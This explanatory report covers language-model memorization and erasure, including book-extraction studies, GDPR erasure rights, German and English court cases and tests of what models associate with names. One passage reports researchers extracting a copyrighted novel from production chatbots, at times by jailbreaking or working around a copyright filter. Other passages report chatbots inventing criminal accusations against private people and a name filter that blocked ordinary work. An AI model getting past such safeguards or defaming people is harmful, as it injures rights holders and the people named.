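Coverage of 96.3% means that Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the book in short pieces when prompted with the text just before each piece. Someone would need the book to write those prompts, so this alone wouldn't give them a free copy. But Cooper and colleagues also got the model to write out a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book from its first few words.

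Larger models usually recite more, but size doesn't explain why DeepSeek's model has a coverage of 12% and Llama 3.1 70B, which is about as large, has 96%. The evidence strongly suggests that both trained on the whole book, so other training choices must matter too.

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce few other books as fully. Its coverage was 81% for *1984*, 69% for *The Hobbit* and 49% for *The Alchemist*, but less than 2% for most of the 200 books. It could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Longer prompts bring out more text, though. Its coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

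Models probably memorize more of famous books because the training data contains more copies and quotations of them. In Hubble, where the books had equal numbers of copies, fame made hardly any difference.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, but these don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. Counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok began reciting the book without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), although the researchers had to work around Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text.

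The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows that it had a working safeguard, but it may still have memorized the other chapters. Most of the tests on 12 other books recovered 10% or less.

### Wording, plot and existence

The publisher might want the model to lose the book's exact wording, its plot and characters, or any knowledge that the book exists. Nobody seems to have retrained a large model without full copies of the book to see which of these it would lose, but there is some indirect evidence.

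The best clue to where models learn the book's wording comes from Phi 4, whose developers left whole copyrighted books out of its training data. Even so, 1.7% of the first Harry Potter novel, roughly 1,400 words, was extractable from the model. Cooper and colleagues found each extractable passage on at least three web pages, so Phi 4 could have learned them from quotations. More of the novel was extractable from Phi 4 than from Pythia 12B, which had trained on the book itself.

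However, Phi 4 is a fairly small model. Llama 2 13B, which is about the same size, had a coverage of only 3.0% even though it had trained on the full text. A model as large as Llama 3.1 70B might therefore learn much more than 1.7% of the book from quotations alone, though most of that would be scattered famous lines. Deleting the full copies would probably stop a model from replacing the book but not from quoting it. The company would also need to look for long excerpts and slightly altered copies, because retrained models can complete deleted passages if near-duplicates remain in the training data.

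Deleting the full copies would have much less effect on a model's ability to reproduce the plot and characters. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered no passage long enough to count as extraction. The model instead wrote its own version of the opening, in which the young knight Ser Waymar faces the Others, the book's icy monsters. The researchers noticed similar borrowing of plots, themes and names with every model, though they didn't measure it.

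GPT-4.1 could have learned that scene from the novel or from any of the many summaries of it. The same is true of Harry Potter's friends, his school and his enemies. In earlier experiments, models kept many facts even after researchers removed the pages or sentences that stated them. Deleting the novels would probably remove only the details that nobody else has written down. But if an obscure novel has only one copy and two short reviews, most of its plot may be in that copy alone.

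This is a problem for the publisher because copyright can protect distinctive characters and detailed plots as well as wording. Like the image generator that could draw Mickey Mouse, a language model could write about Harry Potter without training on the novels.

To remove the knowledge that the book exists, a company would have to delete every page that names it, including news stories, school reading lists and bookshop catalogs. Copyright gives the publisher no right to demand this. The publisher probably wouldn't want it either, since a chatbot trained without any mention of the book couldn't recommend it.

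### The 2023 attempt to unlearn Harry Potter

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), an early and well-known unlearning experiment, confused these targets. It tried to make the chat version of Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books, with the stated aim of imitating a model retrained without them.

They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more inclined to mention Ron or Hogwarts. Then they compared the scores that the two versions gave each possible next token and calculated

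$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

where v is a token's score and α is a positive constant. Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the original and 13 in the copy, while "her" scores 6 in both. With α set to 5, "Ron" falls to -5 and "her" stays at 6, so "her" becomes the preferred word.

The formula didn't work when the original model was already almost certain of a name. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the model on the altered text and combined its predictions with the formula's scores. They then trained the model to make these generic predictions when it read the original text. This training took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the model's original training.

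When asked who Harry Potter is, the model now described him as a British actor, writer and director. It listed Harry's two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon. Its scores on seven general tests fell by at most 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But a model retrained without the novels would almost certainly have named Ron and Hermione, because so many other pages mention them. Eldan and Russinovich replaced the names, and so imitated a model trained without any text about Harry Potter. There was also little wording to remove, at least from the first novel, for which the base version of Llama 2 7B has a coverage of just 0.5%.

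Later tests found that the model's answers were wrong and inconsistent. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that one answer was that there was no book series called "Harry Potter", while another described *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* as a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty. Neither answer helps a rights holder, and the second credits the book to the wrong author.

The model could also still identify Harry Potter when asked in Russian. According to *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), it replied that he is a fictional character from the novels of J.K. Rowling. The training had apparently suppressed the answer in English but left it available in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) likewise concluded that removing Harry Potter is "harder than reported".

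### Nine German songs in ChatGPT

Whether a rights holder can demand changes to the model itself, not just its answers, depends partly on whether the law treats memorized text as a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that memorized text is a copy. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* lists "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken" among them.

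GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court found the original elements of the lyrics still recognizable, despite mistakes in some of the output. The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output because OpenAI had chosen the training data and the prompts were simple. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues consider the case against a developer weaker if someone had to run hundreds or thousands of prompts to get the text.

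The court also found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and it ruled that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. German law has an exception that lets companies copy works to analyze text and data. According to De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court accepted that this exception may cover training, but not when the model memorizes a protected work.

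The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, as the law firm Taylor Wessing reports in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). However, it rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The order names the songs but not the web pages that OpenAI used. If the lyrics inside the model count as a copy, a filter that blocks them in the output leaves that copy in place, and unlearning that only suppresses them could do the same. The safest response would be to delete the lyrics from the training data and retrain, which would mean finding them on every lyrics site and fan page. They should be easier to find than a novel's plot, because they are short and their wording is fixed. Pages that only discuss the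 songs could stay in the training data.

The ruling isn't final. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The strength of GEMA's evidence matters. In two American cases, judges found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues note that the writers who sued hadn't shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. One of them, Richard Kadrey, sued Meta. His novel *Sandman Slim* has a coverage of 0.4% in Llama 3.1 70B, so he may have had little memorized text to show.

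### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court reached an apparently opposite conclusion in a case that the photo agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025).

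The remaining claim was about importing the finished model. English law restricts the import of an "article" that is an "infringing copy". The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that a model could in principle be an article. But she found that training had changed the model's parameters without storing any of Getty's works in them, and wrote that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

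The English and Munich courts answered different questions. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty never argued that the model stored its photographs. The Munich court had to decide whether particular lyrics were in a model that could reproduce them. An English court might rule differently on a language model that can reproduce most of a novel.

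CMS reports that Getty did win a narrow point about trademarks, because Stable Diffusion had sometimes produced images with Getty's watermarks. A watermark is the one part of a Getty photograph that also appears on a huge number of others, so deleting any single photograph would not have stopped the model from producing it.

In December 2025, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She found that the point was new and important and that the appeal had a real prospect of success (The National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) confirms that the question will go to the Court of Appeal.

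If Getty wins, a model could be unlawful in the UK because of how its developer made it, even if nobody can extract a photograph from it. Removing memorized works afterwards wouldn't make the model lawful. The developer might have to obtain a license or train a new model without the works.

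## A private person's erasure request

If the woman with the newsletter lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her rights over her phone number, even though she has no copyright in it. The law covers any information about an identifiable person, including details that are already public.

### What the law lets her demand

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, sometimes called the right to be forgotten. It applies only on certain grounds, such as when a company no longer needs the data or the person withdraws consent. AI companies generally don't ask for consent to train on web pages, so those grounds may not help her much. She could argue that the company used her number unlawfully. She could also object to its use, and the company would then need an overriding reason to continue.

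The company normally has one month to respond, or up to three for complicated requests. The law makes exceptions for freedom of expression and the public interest, but these matter far more for public figures than for private people.

Her number could be in the stored training data, the model's parameters and the chatbot's answers. The right to erasure clearly applies to a stored copy of the newsletter and to an answer that gives out her number. Regulators disagree about whether it also applies to the parameters.

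### Do a model's parameters contain personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, argues that language models don't store personal data. In its example, a model handles the name Mia Müller as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The token "Mü" also begins "Mühe", the German word for effort. According to the paper, the model holds only the relationships that make "ller" or "he" likely to come next, and these don't point to a person the way a vehicle identification number does.

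This argument would wrongly imply that a text file contains no personal data. A text file also stores a name as letters that occur in other words, but software can put them back in order. A model has no such file, but if it completes a person's name with the right email address, as the Hubble models did, something in its parameters must connect the two.

Hamburg's other, better argument relies on EU case law, under which data counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by legal means and without disproportionate effort. One research team spent just $200 on the queries for an extraction attack, but Hamburg objects that this figure leaves out the expertise, the time and the nine terabytes of text needed to check which outputs were real. That objection is fair for an attacker trying to extract strangers' details, but it doesn't apply to someone who knows the woman's name, asks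 the chatbot for her number and checks the answer by dialing it.

If Hamburg is right, the woman can make demands about the training data and the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not about the model. Unlawful training also wouldn't make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

National regulators had no common position on whether models trained on personal data are anonymous, so the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates them, for an opinion. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that such models are not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that anyone could extract that person's data from the model's parameters or obtain it through prompts, even by accident.

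Regulators should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model, taking into account cost and the available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB lists evidence a developer could offer, such as filtering of the training data, differential privacy and tests against extraction. It warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test.

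Many large models would probably fail the test, given how much text researchers have extracted from them. There is a good case that VaultGemma would pass for details that appear in a single sequence, but a weaker one for people whose details are repeated. However, the test concerns the whole model, so a model can fail by reproducing one man's biography even if it contains nothing about the woman's phone number.

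If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase part of the training data. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. Regulators can consider the cost, the risk to people and whether retraining would solve the problem. A regulator seems very unlikely to order a company to destroy a large model over a single phone number.

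Under both positions, the GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, even if its training was unlawful. But the EDPB expects the developer to prove that the model is anonymous, whereas Hamburg assumes that all language models are free of personal data.

### Guidance and proposed changes in 2026

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025 and covers the right to object as a separate topic. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, the commission reported that it had been in talks with several global companies about AI agents and model training.

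The GDPR itself may also change. On October 21, 2026, the EU's national governments agreed on their negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new article would state that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already rely on this legal basis, but whether they may do so has been disputed.

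The change would make it harder for the woman to argue that training on her number was unlawful from the start. She would depend more on her right to object, which the EDPB confirms applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interest. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data, so the disagreement over parameters would probably continue.

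None of this is law yet. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate.

### A phone number on one obscure page

Suppose the newsletter with the woman's phone number is on her club's website. She should start by asking the club to take it down. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so they could read the number on the live page even if the AI company had kept it out of its training data.

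The company then has to find the copies. A search for the digits should catch every version of the newsletter, but it will also produce false matches. There are ten million possible seven-digit numbers. If the training data contains a billion seven-digit strings, including prices and part numbers, each possible number will turn up about 100 times on average by chance. To rule out the false matches, the company would need to look near each match for her name, the club or an area code. It could then replace the digits and keep the rest of the newsletter.

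Next, it should check whether the model has learned the number. It probably hasn't, since a single page usually leaves little behind in a large model. But asking the chatbot a few times isn't a reliable check. If the model gives each correct digit a probability of 60%, it will produce the whole number in about 3% of its answers:

$$0.6^7 \approx 0.028$$

Ten test questions would then have a 75% chance of missing it.

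The company can do better because it has access to the model's probabilities. It could put the woman's name in a prompt and compare the probability of her number with those of 10,000 random numbers with the same local prefix. If the model hasn't learned her number, her number should rank first in only about one in 10,000 such tests. The company should also try the opening of the newsletter as a prompt. The EDPB suggests letting people submit the prompts that revealed their data so the company can reproduce the problem.

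It then has three main options:

| Measure | What it changes | When it takes effect | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the number from the training data | Models trained from scratch afterwards | With the next full training run, possibly many months later | The current model |
| Unlearning | The current model | Possibly within days | Perhaps a suppressed memory, and any older copies of the model |
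| Blocking the number in outputs | The chatbot's answers | Possibly the same day | The training data and the parameters |

Deletion is the most reliable way to keep the number out of future models, as long as the company finds every copy. It doesn't remove the number from a new version that starts from the current model's parameters. The EDPB also suggests that companies wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it. An objection during that period would keep the number out of the model.

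Unlearning makes sense only if the tests show that the model can produce the number. Otherwise the company gains nothing and risks damaging the model's knowledge about other people. After unlearning, the company should repeat the newsletter prompt, since a model that refuses a direct question may still complete the page with the number.

A filter is the fastest option, but the company has to protect the filter's copy of the number. Storing the number in scrambled form, as a hash, gives little protection without a secret key, because anyone who obtained the stored hashes could try all ten million possible numbers in seconds. A simple filter would also miss a number that the chatbot writes out in words, and it can't block the number when people run the model on their own computers.

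One month is enough time to delete the number from stored data and set up a filter, but not usually to train a new model. Those two steps would meet the company's obligations under Hamburg's view, but the EDPB's view is that the parameters might still contain her number. The EDPB lists output filters and techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data as useful safeguards, but it doesn't equate them with erasure.

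### The false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were made up. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organization, filed on his behalf. But ChatGPT gave the correct hometown, Trondheim, and the right number of sons.

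The news site The Decoder reported that the source of the true details was unclear. They may have come from a page about him, but the model could also have produced them by chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and having three children isn't unusual.

Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that invented statements are new text, not copies of incorrect training data. Some false answers repeat a false web page, so OpenAI would first have to search its training data for Holmen's name. If no page accuses him of murder, there is no false page to delete. The model may have generated the story from patterns in thousands of genuine crime reports about other people, and removing any one report would change almost nothing. Deleting accurate pages about Holmen could make the problem worse, because the model would have fewer facts about him to learn from.

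So the complaint relies on accuracy instead of erasure. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about Holmen, and it also suggests a fine.

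It isn't obvious what would count as an accurate result. Answering Holmen's question fully would require training the model on more information about a private man who may not want that. A reply that the model has no reliable information about him would also be accurate and would require less personal data.

Checking that the correction worked would also take repeated tests, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. To be 95% confident that the story appears in fewer than one in 1,000 answers, OpenAI would need about 3,000 answers in a row without it.

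OpenAI sent Holmen a standard reply when he complained. It later added web search to ChatGPT, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the chatbot stopped repeating the story. noyb worries that the false data may still be inside the model. In an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI had said that it could only block data on certain prompts, not correct it. noyb argues that the GDPR applies equally to data a company holds internally and data it shows to users.

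That argument is stronger for the phone number than for the murder story. If no document contained the accusation, the parameters may not contain it either. The model may instead tend to produce false biographies for names that rarely appear in its training data. The EDPB does recognize that a model can output inaccurate personal data that it inferred statistically. Hamburg maintains that the accuracy rule doesn't apply to the model, but would still let someone in Holmen's position demand a correction of the output.

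noyb filed the complaint in Norway on March 20, 2025, and argued that the Norwegian regulator should decide it because OpenAI's Irish office had no real say over the model. The Irish Data Protection Commission had nevertheless taken the lead by the end of June 2025. noyb's record of the case still listed no decision in late November 2026.

### How one person's removal can expose someone else

Removing one person's details from the training data can expose someone else who never made a request. Borkar and colleagues extracted email addresses from a model, deleted those addresses from the training data, and retrained the model. They could then extract other people's addresses. Deleting a random 10% of all the addresses had a similar result.

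The random version is closer to real requests, because people who ask for erasure usually don't know whether the model has learned their details.

Part of the effect may come from the test method, which took the model's most probable token at every step and so produced only one answer per prompt. When the deletion removes an address from that answer, the next most likely address can take its place. Someone who sampled several answers to the same prompt might have found the second address before the deletion.

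Adding people's details can cause leaks too. Borkar and colleagues trained ten versions of GPT-2 XL on 10% to 100% of the addresses, in steps of 10%, with each set including all the smaller ones. Each model went through its data three times. This time they let the answers vary. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of the addresses and 283 from the model trained on all of them.

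The newly added addresses explain only part of this increase. The model trained on all the addresses leaked about 7.5 times as many of the first 10% as the model trained on only that 10%. In 41 of 45 such comparisons, the model trained on more addresses leaked more of the addresses that both models were trained on.

A model can output an address for the first time after a later stage of training, even though it saw the address earlier. Overlapping names seem to be an important trigger. For instance, training on messages from several people named John might lead the model to output an address it saw earlier for a different John. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that had emerged this way, removed the later text with matching names and repeated that stage of training. The model then output only ten of the addresses.

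They studied only email addresses, which they added by fine-tuning models with at most eight billion parameters. The effect could be weaker for phone numbers because they don't contain first names, though local numbers do share prefixes.

A company that retrains after every request would have to check each new model for everyone else's details, and each check covers only the prompts the company tries. Processing requests in batches means fewer rounds of retraining, but the company still has to check for the details of people who stay in the data. The next scheduled model will usually include new pages too, which can expose people whose data hasn't changed. Those people haven't filed a request and may never find out about the exposure.

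It would be safer to replace all private phone numbers and email addresses in the training data, including the woman's number, before anyone asks. The EDPB lists this as a possible safeguard. But software can't always tell a private number from a business one, so the model might also lose the numbers of shops and clinics that want people to call.

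## A public figure's erasure request

Suppose a former government minister asks the same AI company to stop its chatbot from mentioning an expenses scandal, and attaches a list of 50 news articles to delete. His legal claim is weaker than that of the woman with the newsletter, because the public has a legitimate interest in how ministers spend its money. Deleting the articles would also have very little effect. If 10,000 documents connect him with the scandal, BLOOM's results suggest that removing 50 would lower a model's accuracy on facts like this one by about 0.02 percentage points.

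### When the public interest outweighs erasure

Article 17(3) of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), lists five exceptions to the right to erasure. A company can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims.

Freedom of expression is the exception most likely to block the minister's request. A developer might also invoke the research exception, which covers statistics too, but it applies only if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Leaving out one politician's pages would hardly do that. The exceptions apply only "to the extent that" the developer needs the data, so it may have to erase one fact about a person but be free to keep another.

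European courts worked out how to balance these interests in cases about search engines. In 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* published a notice about the forced sale of Mario Costeja González's property over social security debts. In 2009, he asked the newspaper to remove the notice from its website because he had settled the matter years earlier. The newspaper refused, so he turned to Google, according to *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* in Inimõigustegiid, an Estonian guide to human rights cases.

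The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with him in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). It held that a search engine may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even if the page itself is lawful and stays online. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, privacy normally outweighs both the search company's profits and the public's interest in finding the page by name. The outcome can be different if the person plays a role in public life.

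The GDPR later made these requests easier. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019) explains that people once needed compelling grounds to object. Now they only have to describe their situation, such as trouble finding a job, and the search company needs compelling grounds to keep the link. Regulators consider whether the person has a public role, whether the information concerns their professional life, and whether it is about a minor offense from long ago. At least the first two factors count against the minister.

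In practice, the outcome of an erasure request depends heavily on the type of fact. In its first five years of handling such requests, Google approved 3% to 34% of those in categories such as political and professional information, but 48% to 97% in categories such as home addresses, ethnicity and sexual orientation (figures quoted in Staufer, 2025, *What Should LLMs Forget?*).

### Why a model has no link to remove

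A search engine keeps an index of which pages contain which words. To delist a newspaper article about a person, the search company stops showing it in results for that person's name. The European Data Protection Board notes that the article stays in the index and on the newspaper's website, so people can still find it with other search terms.

A model has no entry linking the minister's name to an article. It learned about the scandal from thousands of pages, and the scandal could come up when someone asks who he is, which ministers have resigned, or why voters distrust politicians. If the chatbot also searches the web, the company could make it skip a delisted page when a user asks about him by name, but this wouldn't change what the model learned in training.

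The closest equivalent inside the model would be to weaken its ability to recall the fact from the name, but not the name from the fact. Some unlearning methods partly do this by accident. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained picture-and-text models on 60 invented people, then tried to make them unlearn five. In one test, accuracy on questions about those five people's details fell from 99% to 45%. But when the question gave a detail, a document or a picture and asked who the person was, accuracy fell only from 70% to 49%.

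Sun and colleagues count the surviving routes as failures, which makes sense for a private person who wants everything gone. For search engines, however, the law is meant to leave open routes that don't start from the person's name. The method would still fail by that standard, since 45% is far too high, but a developer who wanted to imitate delisting would need a different test. Sun and colleagues also found that unlearning worked less well on redundant information, which is a problem for anyone with a lot of press coverage.

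### What developers do with these requests

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses. They have to supply the information, links to chats where it appeared, their reasons and proof of identity.

OpenAI then weighs factors that closely resemble the search engine criteria. They include the person's role in public life, whether the information relates to that role, and how accurate, old and sensitive the information is. No single factor is decisive, and OpenAI warns that it can't independently investigate disputed facts. The policy describes the remedy only as keeping information out of responses, and doesn't mention deleting training documents or changing the model.

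OpenAI also trains its models to decline to provide certain private or sensitive information about individuals, even if it is publicly available. A model could therefore withhold a celebrity's home address without an erasure request, although it may still have learned the address.

In a complaint that Ireland's DPC (2026) treated as settled, another AI developer found no trace of the person's verified email address in its training data. It said it would filter the person's verified personal data out of future training runs and wouldn't train on content from their account. Filtering works well for an email address, but filtering out every page with a politician's name would remove much of the reporting on elections, as well as pages about other people with the same name.

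Regulators have barely tested these policies. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the complaint about a wrong date of birth in ChatGPT was his. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the case reached a complaints unit at the Irish regulator in January 2025 and was still pending late that year. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, only one European regulator has published a final enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

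Schrems is a public figure, but that shouldn't count for much here, because the public gains nothing from a wrong birthday.

### The names ChatGPT couldn't write

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It gave an error message and ended the chat, as Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

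OpenAI had blocked the names without removing the associated information from its models. Willison (2024) points out that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the API through which other software uses OpenAI's models.

Some of the people had an obvious reason to complain. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and Techdirt dates the first reports that his name was blocked to about a month later. Scorza was on the board of Italy's data protection authority, according to Mind Matters. ZME Science reports that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and that the company fixed the problem within a day. OpenAI didn't explain the other names, which stayed blocked for the time being, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

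A filter like this affects everyone with the same name. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer it was for. When one user set their name to "David Mayer" in ChatGPT, the chatbot wouldn't acknowledge it, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*.

The filter also gets in the way of ordinary work. 404 Media found that typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, even mid-conversation. Turley and Zittrain are law professors, so a student who pasted in an article quoting either of them would have lost the conversation. The filter was broader than delisting, which removes one page from the results for a name. It blocked everything about the name, including accurate information that the public had a right to find.

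Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, describe a worse case. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a child abuser, a con man who cheated widows and an escapee from a psychiatric institution. He had reported on all of these crimes. Copilot also gave his address and phone number. A filter then stopped Copilot from using his name, which Magnussen and Böhme warn could keep readers and employers from finding his work.

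Deleting documents wouldn't have been a good solution either. The articles that put Bernklau's name next to the crimes were probably his own, and they were accurate. Copilot also searches the web, so the error may have arisen when it processed those articles rather than from its training. A better filter would block only the claim that he committed the crimes. It would have to distinguish "Bernklau was convicted" from "Bernklau reported on the conviction", which is much harder than matching a name.

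### WikiMem and what models associate with a name

People can't ask for a correction until they know what a model associates with them. Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem to measure these associations one fact at a time. It covers 243 properties from the public database Wikidata, such as occupation, spouse and blood type, with more than 5,000 sentence templates for stating them. The test completes a sentence about a person with the true value and with 100 false ones, and checks which the model favors.

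A model might favor "London" as a birthplace for almost anyone, so the test also uses scrambled names, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". With Staufer's settings, most of the scoring formula cancels out. What matters for ranking a value v is

$$\log P(v \mid \text{real name}) - \text{average of } \log P(v \mid \text{scrambled name})$$

In an invented example, a model gives London a probability of 10% after Jane Doe's name and 9% after scrambled names. It gives Paris 8% and 2%, respectively. London scores 0.11 and Paris scores 1.39, so Paris ranks first even though London is more likely after Doe's name.

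Staufer tested 15 models, with 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on 200 people from Wikidata. Half had a high web presence, based on their Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions, and half had a low one. The facts were occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship, each in 11 wordings. These are some of the memorization rates under a strict rule, which requires the true value to come first consistently across the wordings:

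| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% |

Every model scored higher on well-known people than on lesser-known people. Model size had a less consistent effect. For example, Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.7% on lesser-known people, lower than the 8B version.

If one successful wording out of 11 is enough, Llama 3.1 8B's rate for well-known people rises above 80%. Staufer suggests that this looser rule may fit the GDPR better, because the legal test is what someone could reasonably retrieve. But under this rule, a model with no information about the person could still put the right value first at least once, by chance, for roughly 10% of the facts.

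Some of the successes may also be guesses based on the name. "Jane" suggests a woman, and scrambling it to "Enaj" removes that clue.

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts the test to commercial chatbots, which don't reveal the probability of any sentence a researcher chooses. The adapted test gives the chatbot the first two letters of a possible answer and asks it to finish the word. Across eight models, it clearly separated 100 famous people from 100 invented names. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commercial models reproduced public figures' religion, party membership and sexual orientation, often with precision above 80%.

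Staufer and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on ordinary EU residents. It was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of 50 features, including eye color (74%) and sexual orientation (83%). This is weak evidence that the model had learned anything about these people, because the letters "bl" narrow down eye color a lot and most people have the same sexual orientation. They acknowledge that you can't tell from the output alone whether the model remembered an answer, inferred it or guessed well. The participants didn't consider 87% of the answers privacy violations, but 72% of participants still wanted to be able to correct or erase what the model generated about them.

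### Between private and public

Many people are neither fully private nor fully public. Costeja González was a private man whose old debt appeared in a newspaper notice. His case against Google put that debt into court records, law textbooks and news stories around the world. A company could once have removed the debt from its training data by deleting a page or two, but it is now widely supported knowledge.

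Something similar may be happening to Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT's murder story about him apparently came from no document, but news reports about noyb's complaint now put his name next to it. A model trained on those reports could learn that the story was false, or it could associate his name more strongly with murder. Deleting the reports would remove the correction too. The public has a good reason to know about ChatGPT's mistake, but much less reason to know where Holmen lives or how many children he has.

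So asking whether someone is a public figure isn't enough. The company has to consider each fact, both for its public interest and for how many documents support it. Here are four invented facts about the former minister:

| Fact | Case for erasure | Documents that state it | What could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| His home address, on an old campaign page | Strong | One | Deleting the address before the next training run |
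| An illness that didn't affect his work | Fairly strong | Thousands | Training the model to decline questions about it, or a filter for that topic |
| The expenses scandal | Weak | Thousands | Removing most of the coverage of him |
| A conflict of interest that a local newspaper uncovered | Weak | One | Deleting the article |

The address is much like the woman's phone number, and the company should handle it the same way, even though the minister is famous. He may have a good claim about the illness too, but the company would have to rely on refusals or a filter to honor it.

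The local newspaper's story is the easiest for a company to erase by mistake. If the minister includes it in a list of 50 links and the company deletes them all, the next model will still contain information about the expenses scandal but may contain none about the conflict of interest.

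## A hazardous topic filtered out of the training data

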